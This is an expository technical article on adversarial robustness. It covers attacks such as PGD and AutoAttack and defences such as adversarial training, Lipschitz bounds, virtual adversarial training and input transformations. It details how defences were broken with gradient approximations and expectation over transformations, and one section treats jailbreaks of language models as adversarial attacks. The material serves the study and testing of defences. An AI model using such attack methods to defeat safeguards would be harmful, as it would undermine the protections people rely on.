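# Consistency training, representation smoothing, input transformations and ensembles as defences against adversarial inputs

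## Adversarial inputs and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model errs, while the correct answer stays the same. In the best-known case, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after each pixel value was changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

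Researchers have been proposing defences against adversarial inputs for more than a decade. Some defences train the model to respond alike to an input and an altered version of it, some make the model's outputs change slowly as the input changes, some clean the input before the model processes it, and some combine several predictions. Many did well against the attacks their designers tried but failed against attacks designed specifically to break them, so a reported gain in robustness means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

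### Why small changes add up

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image's pixel values, and picks one of several classes. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each variable increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the input so that the loss rises.

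Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a linear score. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. If the inputs are on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights have magnitude 0.01 and each input changes by 8/255 (about 0.031), each input adds only 0.0003 to the score, but together they add 0.96. In a two-class model that converts the score to a probability with the logistic function, a shift of that size can lower the probability of the correct class from 62% to 38%. An image twice as wide and twice as high has four times as many inputs, so with weights of the same size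 the score would shift by 3.9.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the contributions tend to cancel. With random signs, the typical shift in this example is 0.017. An attacker instead chooses all the signs together so that the contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on images altered this way, with a change of 0.25 per pixel.

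Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far the argument applies to them. Many are piecewise linear, and the argument assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this assumption. The two lie on different pieces, and the path between them is markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. The sum above explains why many tiny changes can be enough, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

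### Budgets and access

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines adversarial examples relative to an input x that the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is any valid input within distance ε of x for which another class has the highest score. The number ε, called the perturbation budget, limits how much x can be changed. An attack is targeted if it is meant to produce a particular wrong class, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

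Most papers measure the size of an attacker's change with one of two distances. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by that much. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Common budgets for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. Robust accuracies under different norms are not comparable, because a change can be within one budget and exceed the other. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l2 length of 1.74, well over the l2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the l2 budget but exceeds the l-infinity budget. In the linear example, an l2 budget of 0.5 allows a shift of only 0.28.

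Neither norm matches human vision very well. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel produces a large l2 distance although nobody would notice, while faint noise on a plain surface can be visible even within a small budget. The budget must also be small enough that the correct answer doesn't change. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

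The attacker's access matters as much as the budget. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. In the version used in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker lacks only the random values that the defence draws while it runs. In the black-box setting, the attacker submits inputs and observes outputs. One way to attack without access to gradients is to estimate them by changing each input value slightly in turn, which takes 120,001 queries for a single 200-by-200 colour image, by Mucsányi and colleagues' count. Another is to build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on transferability, the tendency of an example made for one model to fool another.

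### Two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. The attacker computes the loss L for the image x and its true label y, computes the gradient with respect to every pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves each pixel by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

where θ stands for the weights. Clipping then keeps the pixel values in their valid range. For a linear model this is the worst possible change under an l-infinity budget. For a deep network it is an approximation, and a cheap one, since it needs only one pass forwards and one backwards through the network.

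Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step on a smaller scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an l-infinity budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move each pixel by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
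3. Project back: wherever a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, return it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, and keep the last point.

For an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the whole change to length ε. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface where the one-step method overshoots. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

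### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed ordinary and one-step adversarial images in equal weight, and the error rate on one-step adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. Mądry and colleagues put the idea in a general form:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

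The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the weights adapt to the altered images. In practice, a few rounds of PGD approximate the maximum. Training against the one-step method is quicker but unreliable, because at large perturbation budgets the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that the method produces and shows no robustness to PGD.

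On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The attacker's access to the network made an even larger difference. With seven steps of PGD, accuracy was 50.0% when the adversarial examples were made on the network itself, 64.2% when they were made on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they were made on a copy with ordinary training. A test with only that last kind of example would have made the network look almost immune. The method also needs much more computation than ordinary training, since each round of PGD takes as much as an ordinary training step. Mucsányi and colleagues put the total at T + 1 times normal training for T rounds, which is eight times for seven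 rounds.

### What a robust accuracy figure means

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The result depends on the attack, and PGD can be a poor choice. Croce and Hein traced its failures to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all logits by a large constant can therefore make PGD fail without changing any of the network's decisions.

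Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- the same search with a loss that rescaling the logits cannot affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, also with nine target classes;
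- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. The variety matters because a model can resist one attack and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under each of the other two. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

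Even so, the result is only an upper bound on the share of inputs for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so further attacks can lower the figure but never raise it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which most defences lack. For one network on handwritten digits, Croce and Hein had a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an upper bound of 93.96% from AutoAttack, so the true value is known to within a percentage point. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test, and Talluri (2026), in the survey and software paper *AUTO-ART*, cites a later attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models.

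An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences with such attacks, although almost all of them had already withstood adaptive tests by their own developers. It concluded that no automatic procedure can replace designing an attack for each defence.

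Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients are missing, random or numerically useless, so they cannot guide an attack to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one and a random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail.

### Four places to intervene

Consistency training adds a term to the training loss that grows with the difference between the model's outputs, or its internal activations, for an input and an altered version of it. Unlike adversarial training, which trains the model to predict the correct label for the altered input, this term does not require a label, so it can also be used with unlabelled data.

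Representation smoothing reduces a network's sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes for a given change in the input. The term has no single standard meaning, but here it covers any method that makes outputs or representations (the numbers an inner layer computes for a given input) change slowly as the input or the representation changes, either by adding a penalty during training or by averaging over random noise.

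Input transformation uses a separate step to compress, denoise or rewrite the input to try to remove the adversarial part before the model processes it. Ensembles combine outputs from several models, layers or views of one input. They help only as far as their members fail on different inputs, so the transferability of attacks between members is their central problem. These families of defences overlap. A consistency term usually lowers sensitivity too, and averaging over noisy copies of an input is both smoothing and a kind of ensemble.

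### From pixels to text

The same ideas apply, less precisely, to language models. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, treats altered images and jailbreaks (prompts that draw objectionable content out of a language model) as two settings of one robustness problem. Text has no pixel values to change by 8/255, so the attacker is instead limited to semantic-preserving perturbations, which leave the meaning of the input, and so the correct response, unchanged. A clean prompt states the request plainly, and a wrapped prompt surrounds the same request with misleading or manipulative text. For example, the right answer to a factual question stays the same when a user adds a wrong guess, and refusal is still the right response when a user hides a dangerous request inside a story.

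No norm can check that condition, and many attackers ignore it. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a black-box attack in which the attacker may use any prompt and learns only from the model's answers. Attackers who have a model's weights can also use gradients to choose the words they add.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the behaviour the defence should prevent. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, also has to be measured, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0%. It is the counterpart of a classifier's lost accuracy on unaltered images. Scoring is also harder than checking a classifier's label, because a person or an automatic judge has to decide whether a paragraph of text is harmful. Robey compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts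 and responses to measure how often the judges were wrong.

A failed attack proves little about the robustness of a language model, as is also true for images. Such attacks usually aim for a reply that opens with agreement. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues, who instead used a goal that scores the model's whole range of likely replies. This raised the attack success rate on a defended model from 2% to 50%.

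## 2013 to 2017: penalising sensitivity to small input changes

Work on defences began with the discovery that deep networks are extremely sensitive to certain small input changes that random noise almost never produces. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest l2 change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (a root-mean-square average, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced small networks' accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits hardly readable.

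In the same experiments, reducing sensitivity also reduced accuracy. Weight decay keeps a model's weights small by adding the sum of their squares to the loss. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the strength of weight decay in a linear classifier from 0.0001 to 1, the average change needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its error on ordinary test images rose from 7.4% to 20%.

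### The Lipschitz constant and the margin bound

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on sensitivity. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖ for every x and δ

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant under the l2 norm is the matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and cannot lengthen a change. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the whole network's constant.

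A known constant turns a classifier's lead into a guarantee. Suppose that every logit has constant L and that the top logit leads the runner-up by m. A change of l2 length d can lower the top logit by at most L × d and raise a rival by at most L × d, so the lead shrinks by at most 2 × L × d. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

d < m / (2L)

This distance is a certified radius, meaning that the prediction provably cannot change within it. For a network with two layers of spectral norms 3 and 5, L is at most 15, so a lead of 4 gives a certified radius of 4/30, or about 0.133.

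The product of spectral norms gives a slightly better guarantee because it limits the combined movement of all the logits. If one logit falls by the full L × d, the others cannot move at all. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 × L × d, and the radius in the example grows to 0.189. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that the bound is tight if only the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Both radii are well below 0.5, the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is also only that the prediction will not change, so a network that misclassifies an image stays wrong throughout the radius.

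### Why the product is usually too large

Szegedy and colleagues computed the bound for each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The eight values ranged from 2.75 to 11, which is modest for a single layer, but their product is about 790,000. Even with a lead of 4, the certified radius would be about 0.0000036, roughly a thousandth of the smallest step in a single pixel value.

The product of the spectral norms is exact only when each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer of the example multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 1 and 5. The product of the spectral norms is still 15, but the two layers together multiply the coordinates by 3 and 5, so the true constant is 5. The radius from m/(2L) is then 0.4, three times the earlier figure. ReLU widens the gap between the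 product and the true constant, because it blocks part of the change wherever it outputs zero.

The product also covers every possible input, although only inputs close to a given image matter for that image. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes several tighter calculations. SeqLip accounts for how the stretched directions line up between layers. CLEVER estimates a local constant from sampled gradients, which gives a tighter figure but not a proven bound. Exact local calculations exist, but only for small networks.

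Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one rules them out. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

### Penalties on derivatives and weights

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that records how fast each output changes with each input. Penalising its size should make a network less sensitive around its training images. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes an early defence of this kind, Gu and Rigazio's deep contractive networks. Computing the full Jacobian took too much computation, so Gu and Rigazio penalised the sum of the sizes of the Jacobians between neighbouring layers. Their networks did not make significantly fewer errors on ordinary test images, and Miyato and colleagues suspect that the layer-by-layer approximation was the cause. The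 approximation has the same weakness as the product bound, because it penalises stretching in one layer even where the next layer cancels it.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes less compute, because it has one entry per pixel instead of one per pixel and class. To a first approximation, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε can raise the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised this gradient and found that their networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, which is a weak test, as Mądry and colleagues' transfer results showed. The penalty controls the slope only at the training image itself. The loss can be flat there but steep a short distance away. The network is then still vulnerable, but its gradient is less useful to an attacker who starts from the original image.

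Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, acted on the weights instead. They pointed out that a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2, for example, give a bound of 1,024. For each weight matrix W they added the penalty

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, the norm adds up squared entries, and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when W preserves the length of every vector, so that the layer's constant is exactly 1. Their networks lost less accuracy than ordinary ones under the fast gradient sign method, though a one-step attack says little about stronger ones. Nor did the method come with a certificate. Reaching zero penalty after every weight update would cost too much, so in practice training takes only a few steps towards it and, as Brau and colleagues explain, the layers end up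 merely close to the target.

Later researchers built the limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network. To make a network 1-Lipschitz, training either uses a formula to convert unconstrained parameters into weight matrices with spectral norm at most 1 or searches only among such matrices. Computing the certificate then takes a single run of the network. A large lead for the top class's score over the runner-up is weak evidence of robustness when the Lipschitz constant is unknown. On one CIFAR-10 image tested by Brau and colleagues, ResNet-56, a standard image network, had a lead of 10.2, but an input change of l2 size about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

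These networks also need a loss that rewards large leads. Without one, their certificates are valid but close to zero. More data helps, with diminishing returns. On CIFAR-10, doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The method has been less successful with transformers, the architecture behind language models. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that themselves depend on the input, so no finite constant exists for them. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks, even among designs that replace standard attention.

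Software can also undermine the proof. A common algorithm for computing spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the constant too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues found flaws in one published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of the MNIST digit test set at an l2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

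### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation appeared to give far more robustness than any of these penalties. Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" T, such as 100, before the softmax. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, and used this second network with T set back to 1. Learning from graded probabilities instead of hard labels was meant to make the network's outputs smoother. On one of their networks, the attack success rate fell from 95% to below 0.5%.

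The temperature explains most of this gain. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce very large logits. If the top logit leads by 5 after the division, it leads by 500 before it, so at T = 1 the softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about e^−500. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, which leaves the attacks no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein later traced the same failure in PGD.

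In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) based their attack on logits instead of softmax probabilities, because differences between logits still have useful gradients when the probabilities have saturated. The attack searches for a small input change that closes the gap between the wrong class's logit and the largest of the other logits. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of the inputs they tried, on both distilled and ordinary networks. Defensive distillation became a standard example of gradient masking.

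### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) smooths a network in the direction where it is most sensitive. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced the first version in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. They designed it to reduce errors on ordinary test data, especially when few training images have labels.

The method measures sensitivity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of class probabilities p and q:

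KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ), summed over the classes y

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If a small change to an image moves a two-class prediction from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. For an image x, VAT looks for the change r, of l2 length at most ε, that maximises the divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x + r). The divergence at that r is the local smoothness term. Training minimises the usual loss on labelled images plus α times the average of this term over all images. The prediction for the unaltered image is treated as a fixed target.

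The ordinary gradient cannot find the worst r. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical and the divergence is at its minimum, so its gradient there is zero. Miyato and colleagues use the curvature instead. For small r, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives at r = 0. The worst direction is the one in which the divergence curves most steeply, the dominant eigenvector of H. Power iteration finds it without ever computing H:

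1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along d (one millionth) and compute the gradient of the divergence there. This gradient is approximately proportional to H times d.
3. Rescale the gradient to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if needed.
4. Set r to ε times d.

Each round multiplies d by H, which lengthens the part of d along the direction of greatest curvature more than the rest. If the curvature is 10 in that direction and 1 in another, the first part grows tenfold relative to the second in each round. One round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Training took at most about three times as much computation as usual.

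Virtual adversarial training (VAT) uses the network's own prediction in place of the correct label, so unlabelled images also contribute to the smoothness term. These images tend to push the boundary between classes out of dense groups of images and into the gaps between them. In Miyato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a smaller network had a test error of 14.87% with VAT and 18.56% with random changes of the same length. With all 50,000 labels, VAT lowered the test error from 6.67% to 5.81%.

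The evidence on robustness is much weaker. Miyato and colleagues tested their network on examples that the VAT procedure had generated using either the VAT-trained network or an ordinary one. The VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on them, but neither set came from an attack designed to be stronger than the one used in training. They had also chosen ε for accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the best value produced images that were almost totally corrupted, so the method was smoothing the network's predictions over large changes to the input.

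However, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* that one-step VAT had almost no robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a stronger attack, seven-step PGD. One-step adversarial training has the same weakness.

The idea of a label-free smoothness term proved more useful than VAT's original method. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, adapted VAT to adversarial robustness and compared it with a version that searches for the worst change with PGD. They used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images and tested with a 20-step attack. Compared with training on the labelled images alone, adapted VAT raised robust accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points and the PGD version raised it by 12.9. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial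 Robustness*, found only minor gains from a VAT-like term. They did much better by assigning each unlabelled image a fixed label and then training for robustness on those labels. TRADES, a method for labelled data, combines a similar smoothness term with a PGD search.

### Mixing representations and straightening the loss

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2019) later introduced manifold mixup, which works on a network's inner representations. It runs two training images through the network up to a randomly chosen layer, blends their representations, and trains the network to give an answer blended in the same proportions. For example, a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog should produce probabilities of 70% and 30%. This makes the output change gradually between training examples, but the method does not search for the most harmful direction around any one of them. Verma and colleagues found that it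 improved robustness to one-step attacks but gave no significant improvement against PGD.

Local linearity regularisation addresses the blind spot of gradient penalties directly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) measured how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the budget:

maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · ∇loss(x) |

Training penalises this departure from a straight line together with the slope. A loss that is flat at the image but steep nearby has a large departure, so the network cannot lower the penalty by masking its gradients. A nearly straight loss is also easy to search, which makes training faster than ordinary adversarial training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method reached 47% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 4/255 under a strong white-box attack. Under Croce and Hein's later AutoAttack, a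 CIFAR-10 model trained this way kept about 53% robust accuracy, in line with the original claim. The method's gains probably lasted because, unlike the earlier penalties, it searches the whole budget during training.

### Stable representations and robust accuracy

If a defence works by smoothing, its inner representations should move less under attack, so measuring that movement might be a way to measure robustness. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared the stability of representations with robustness in 48 very small networks, each with two hidden layers and trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits. Three networks had no defence. The other 45 used adversarial training with one of three single-step attacks, with five budgets per attack and three random starts per budget. To measure stability, Ismalej and colleagues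 mapped the last hidden layer into three dimensions, then divided the average distance between an image and its altered version by the typical distance between two unaltered images.

The two measures gave opposite rankings of the defences. When each network was tested on the attack it had trained on, the networks trained on the "l-infinity" attack looked the most robust. They lost 17 percentage points of accuracy at the largest budget, compared with 33 for those trained on the fast gradient sign method. But the representations of the "l-infinity" networks moved the furthest on average across all three attacks.

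This reversal arises mostly because the two attacks change the input by different amounts. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the full budget, whereas this l-infinity attack rescales the gradient so that only its largest entry reaches the budget. At the largest budget, the l-infinity attack's changes had an average l2 length of 0.64, against 2.63 for the fast gradient sign method. Under the fast gradient sign method at that budget, the networks trained on that method did best on both measures, with 53% accuracy and a displacement of 0.21. The l-infinity-trained networks had 19% accuracy and a displacement of 0.30, and the undefended ones had 4% and 0.41.

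Compared with no defence, l-infinity training reduced the displacement of representations by 28% but the accuracy loss by only 16%. The two reductions can differ because a representation can move less than before and still cross the boundary between two classes.

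## 2017 to 2026: transforming the input before classification

Unlike smoothing and adversarial training, which change the network, an input transformation changes only the image. Blurring, compression or cropping is meant to destroy the fragile adversarial changes while leaving the object in the image recognisable. If f is the classifier and g the transformation, the defended system computes f(g(x)). The same g works with any classifier and requires no retraining and no assumptions about the attack.

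Processing strong enough to disrupt an attack also degrades ordinary images. According to *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), the resulting loss of accuracy is the biggest obstacle for most defences of this kind. An attacker who knows the transformation can also search for changes that still fool the classifier after it is applied, and most of the early defences failed for that reason.

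### Squeezing, compressing and rebuilding images

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) starts from the premise that images can take far more distinct values than a classifier needs, which gives an attacker a lot of room to alter the image. A "squeezer" reduces that room, for example by rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The defence runs the classifier on both the original and the squeezed image, and rejects the input if the two predictions differ by more than a set threshold.

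*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that comparing a model's predictions before and after squeezing detected examples from Carlini and Wagner's attacks with 98.80% accuracy on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10. *Feature Squeezing* claimed gains only against attacks not adapted to the defence. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) evaded the detector with little visible distortion by running existing attacks at stronger settings. This probably worked because an image pushed well inside the wrong class keeps its wrong label after squeezing, so the two predictions agree.

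Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels.
- JPEG compression, here at quality 75 out of 100, discards fine patterns that people hardly notice.
- Cropping takes 30 random 90-by-90 pieces of a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each one to full size and averages the 30 predictions.
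- Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image that fits them.
- Image quilting rebuilds the image from 5-by-5 patches, choosing similar ones from a database of a million patches of unaltered images.

Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The rebuilt image z minimises

(distance between z and x on the kept pixels) + 0.03 · TV(z)

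A row of ten pixels of the same grey has a total variation of zero. If an attack alternately raises and lowers them by 0.03, the nine differences of 0.06 add up to 0.54, almost as much as a sharp edge from 0.2 to 0.8. Flattening this ripple moves each pixel by only 0.03, whereas flattening the edge would move each by 0.3. Total variation minimisation therefore tends to remove the ripple and keep the edge. Quilting goes further because the rebuilt image contains no pixel that the attacker changed, although the attacker still influences which patches the method picks.

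Without a transformation, the attacks fooled the classifier almost every time. With random crops it labelled 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, and with total variation minimisation or quilting 30–40%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 76%. However, the attacker in these tests had the network's weights but did not know about the transformation, so the attacks were aimed at f, while Guo and colleagues measured the accuracy of f(g(x)). They expected total variation minimisation and quilting to withstand better-informed attackers too, because both are random and neither has a usable derivative. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that total variation minimisation slows down every prediction, since it solves an optimisation problem for each image, and that quilting lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

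Xie and colleagues (2018) relied only on randomness. Their defence rescales a 299-by-299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. Under the strongest attack they tried, accuracy was 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly.

### Obfuscated gradients

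Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. Seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design makes its gradients useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly. They also identified three causes of obfuscated gradients and proposed a technique for overcoming each.

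Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the defence has no useful derivative. Rounding to eight levels is a simple case:

g(x) = round(7x) / 7

Rounding maps every pixel value between 0.357 and 0.5 to 0.429. A small change to a pixel of 0.40 leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels. Backpropagation multiplies the classifier's gradient by this derivative, so the gradient at the pixels is zero and PGD stays at its starting point.

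The remedy is a differentiable stand-in. The attacker runs the real g forwards but, when computing the gradient, replaces it with a similar function that has a derivative. For a transformation that roughly preserves the image, the identity function will do:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The approximation is wrong for any single pixel but roughly right for many together. If pixel values are spread evenly, a shift of 8/255 moves only about 22% of them to the next level, but each of those changes by 0.143. The average change is still 8/255, so a linear score moves about as far as it would have without the defence. The forward pass must still use the real g. Using the approximation in both passes made the attack much weaker, and the attack failed completely against one defence.

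Thermometer encoding, a related defence, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at a budget of 8/255. The attack reduced this to 0% by using the same encoding without the rounding as its stand-in. Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy, but the attack reduced that to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone.

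Stochastic gradients arise when the defence makes random choices. A gradient computed for one draw may be of little use against the next. The answer, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to attack the average over draws:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

where t is a randomly drawn transformation. At each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over a large choice of random patterns as "computationally impossible", and had tested only small fixed sets of them. But an attack does not have to cover all 12,528 patterns, since fresh samples at every step are enough. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if ten draws out of ten gave a wrong answer.

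Defences that run a long loop of computation can make gradients vanish or explode. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.00003 of it is left, and if each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows almost 14,000-fold. An attacker can avoid the loop through reparameterisation, which means writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

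Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, replaces each input with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found images within the generator's range that the classifier got wrong and that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real defence finds the closest image only approximately, so it shifts these images a little, which often spoils the attack. A stand-in attack succeeded on 45% of the images, so Defense-GAN was the one defence that the study broke only in part.

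PixelDefend also uses a generative model. It changes the input, within the perturbation budget, into an image to which the model assigns a higher probability. Its developers thought a direct attack was impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation needed. Replacing the transformation with the identity function when computing gradients was enough to break the defence.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
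|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Guo and colleagues' transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

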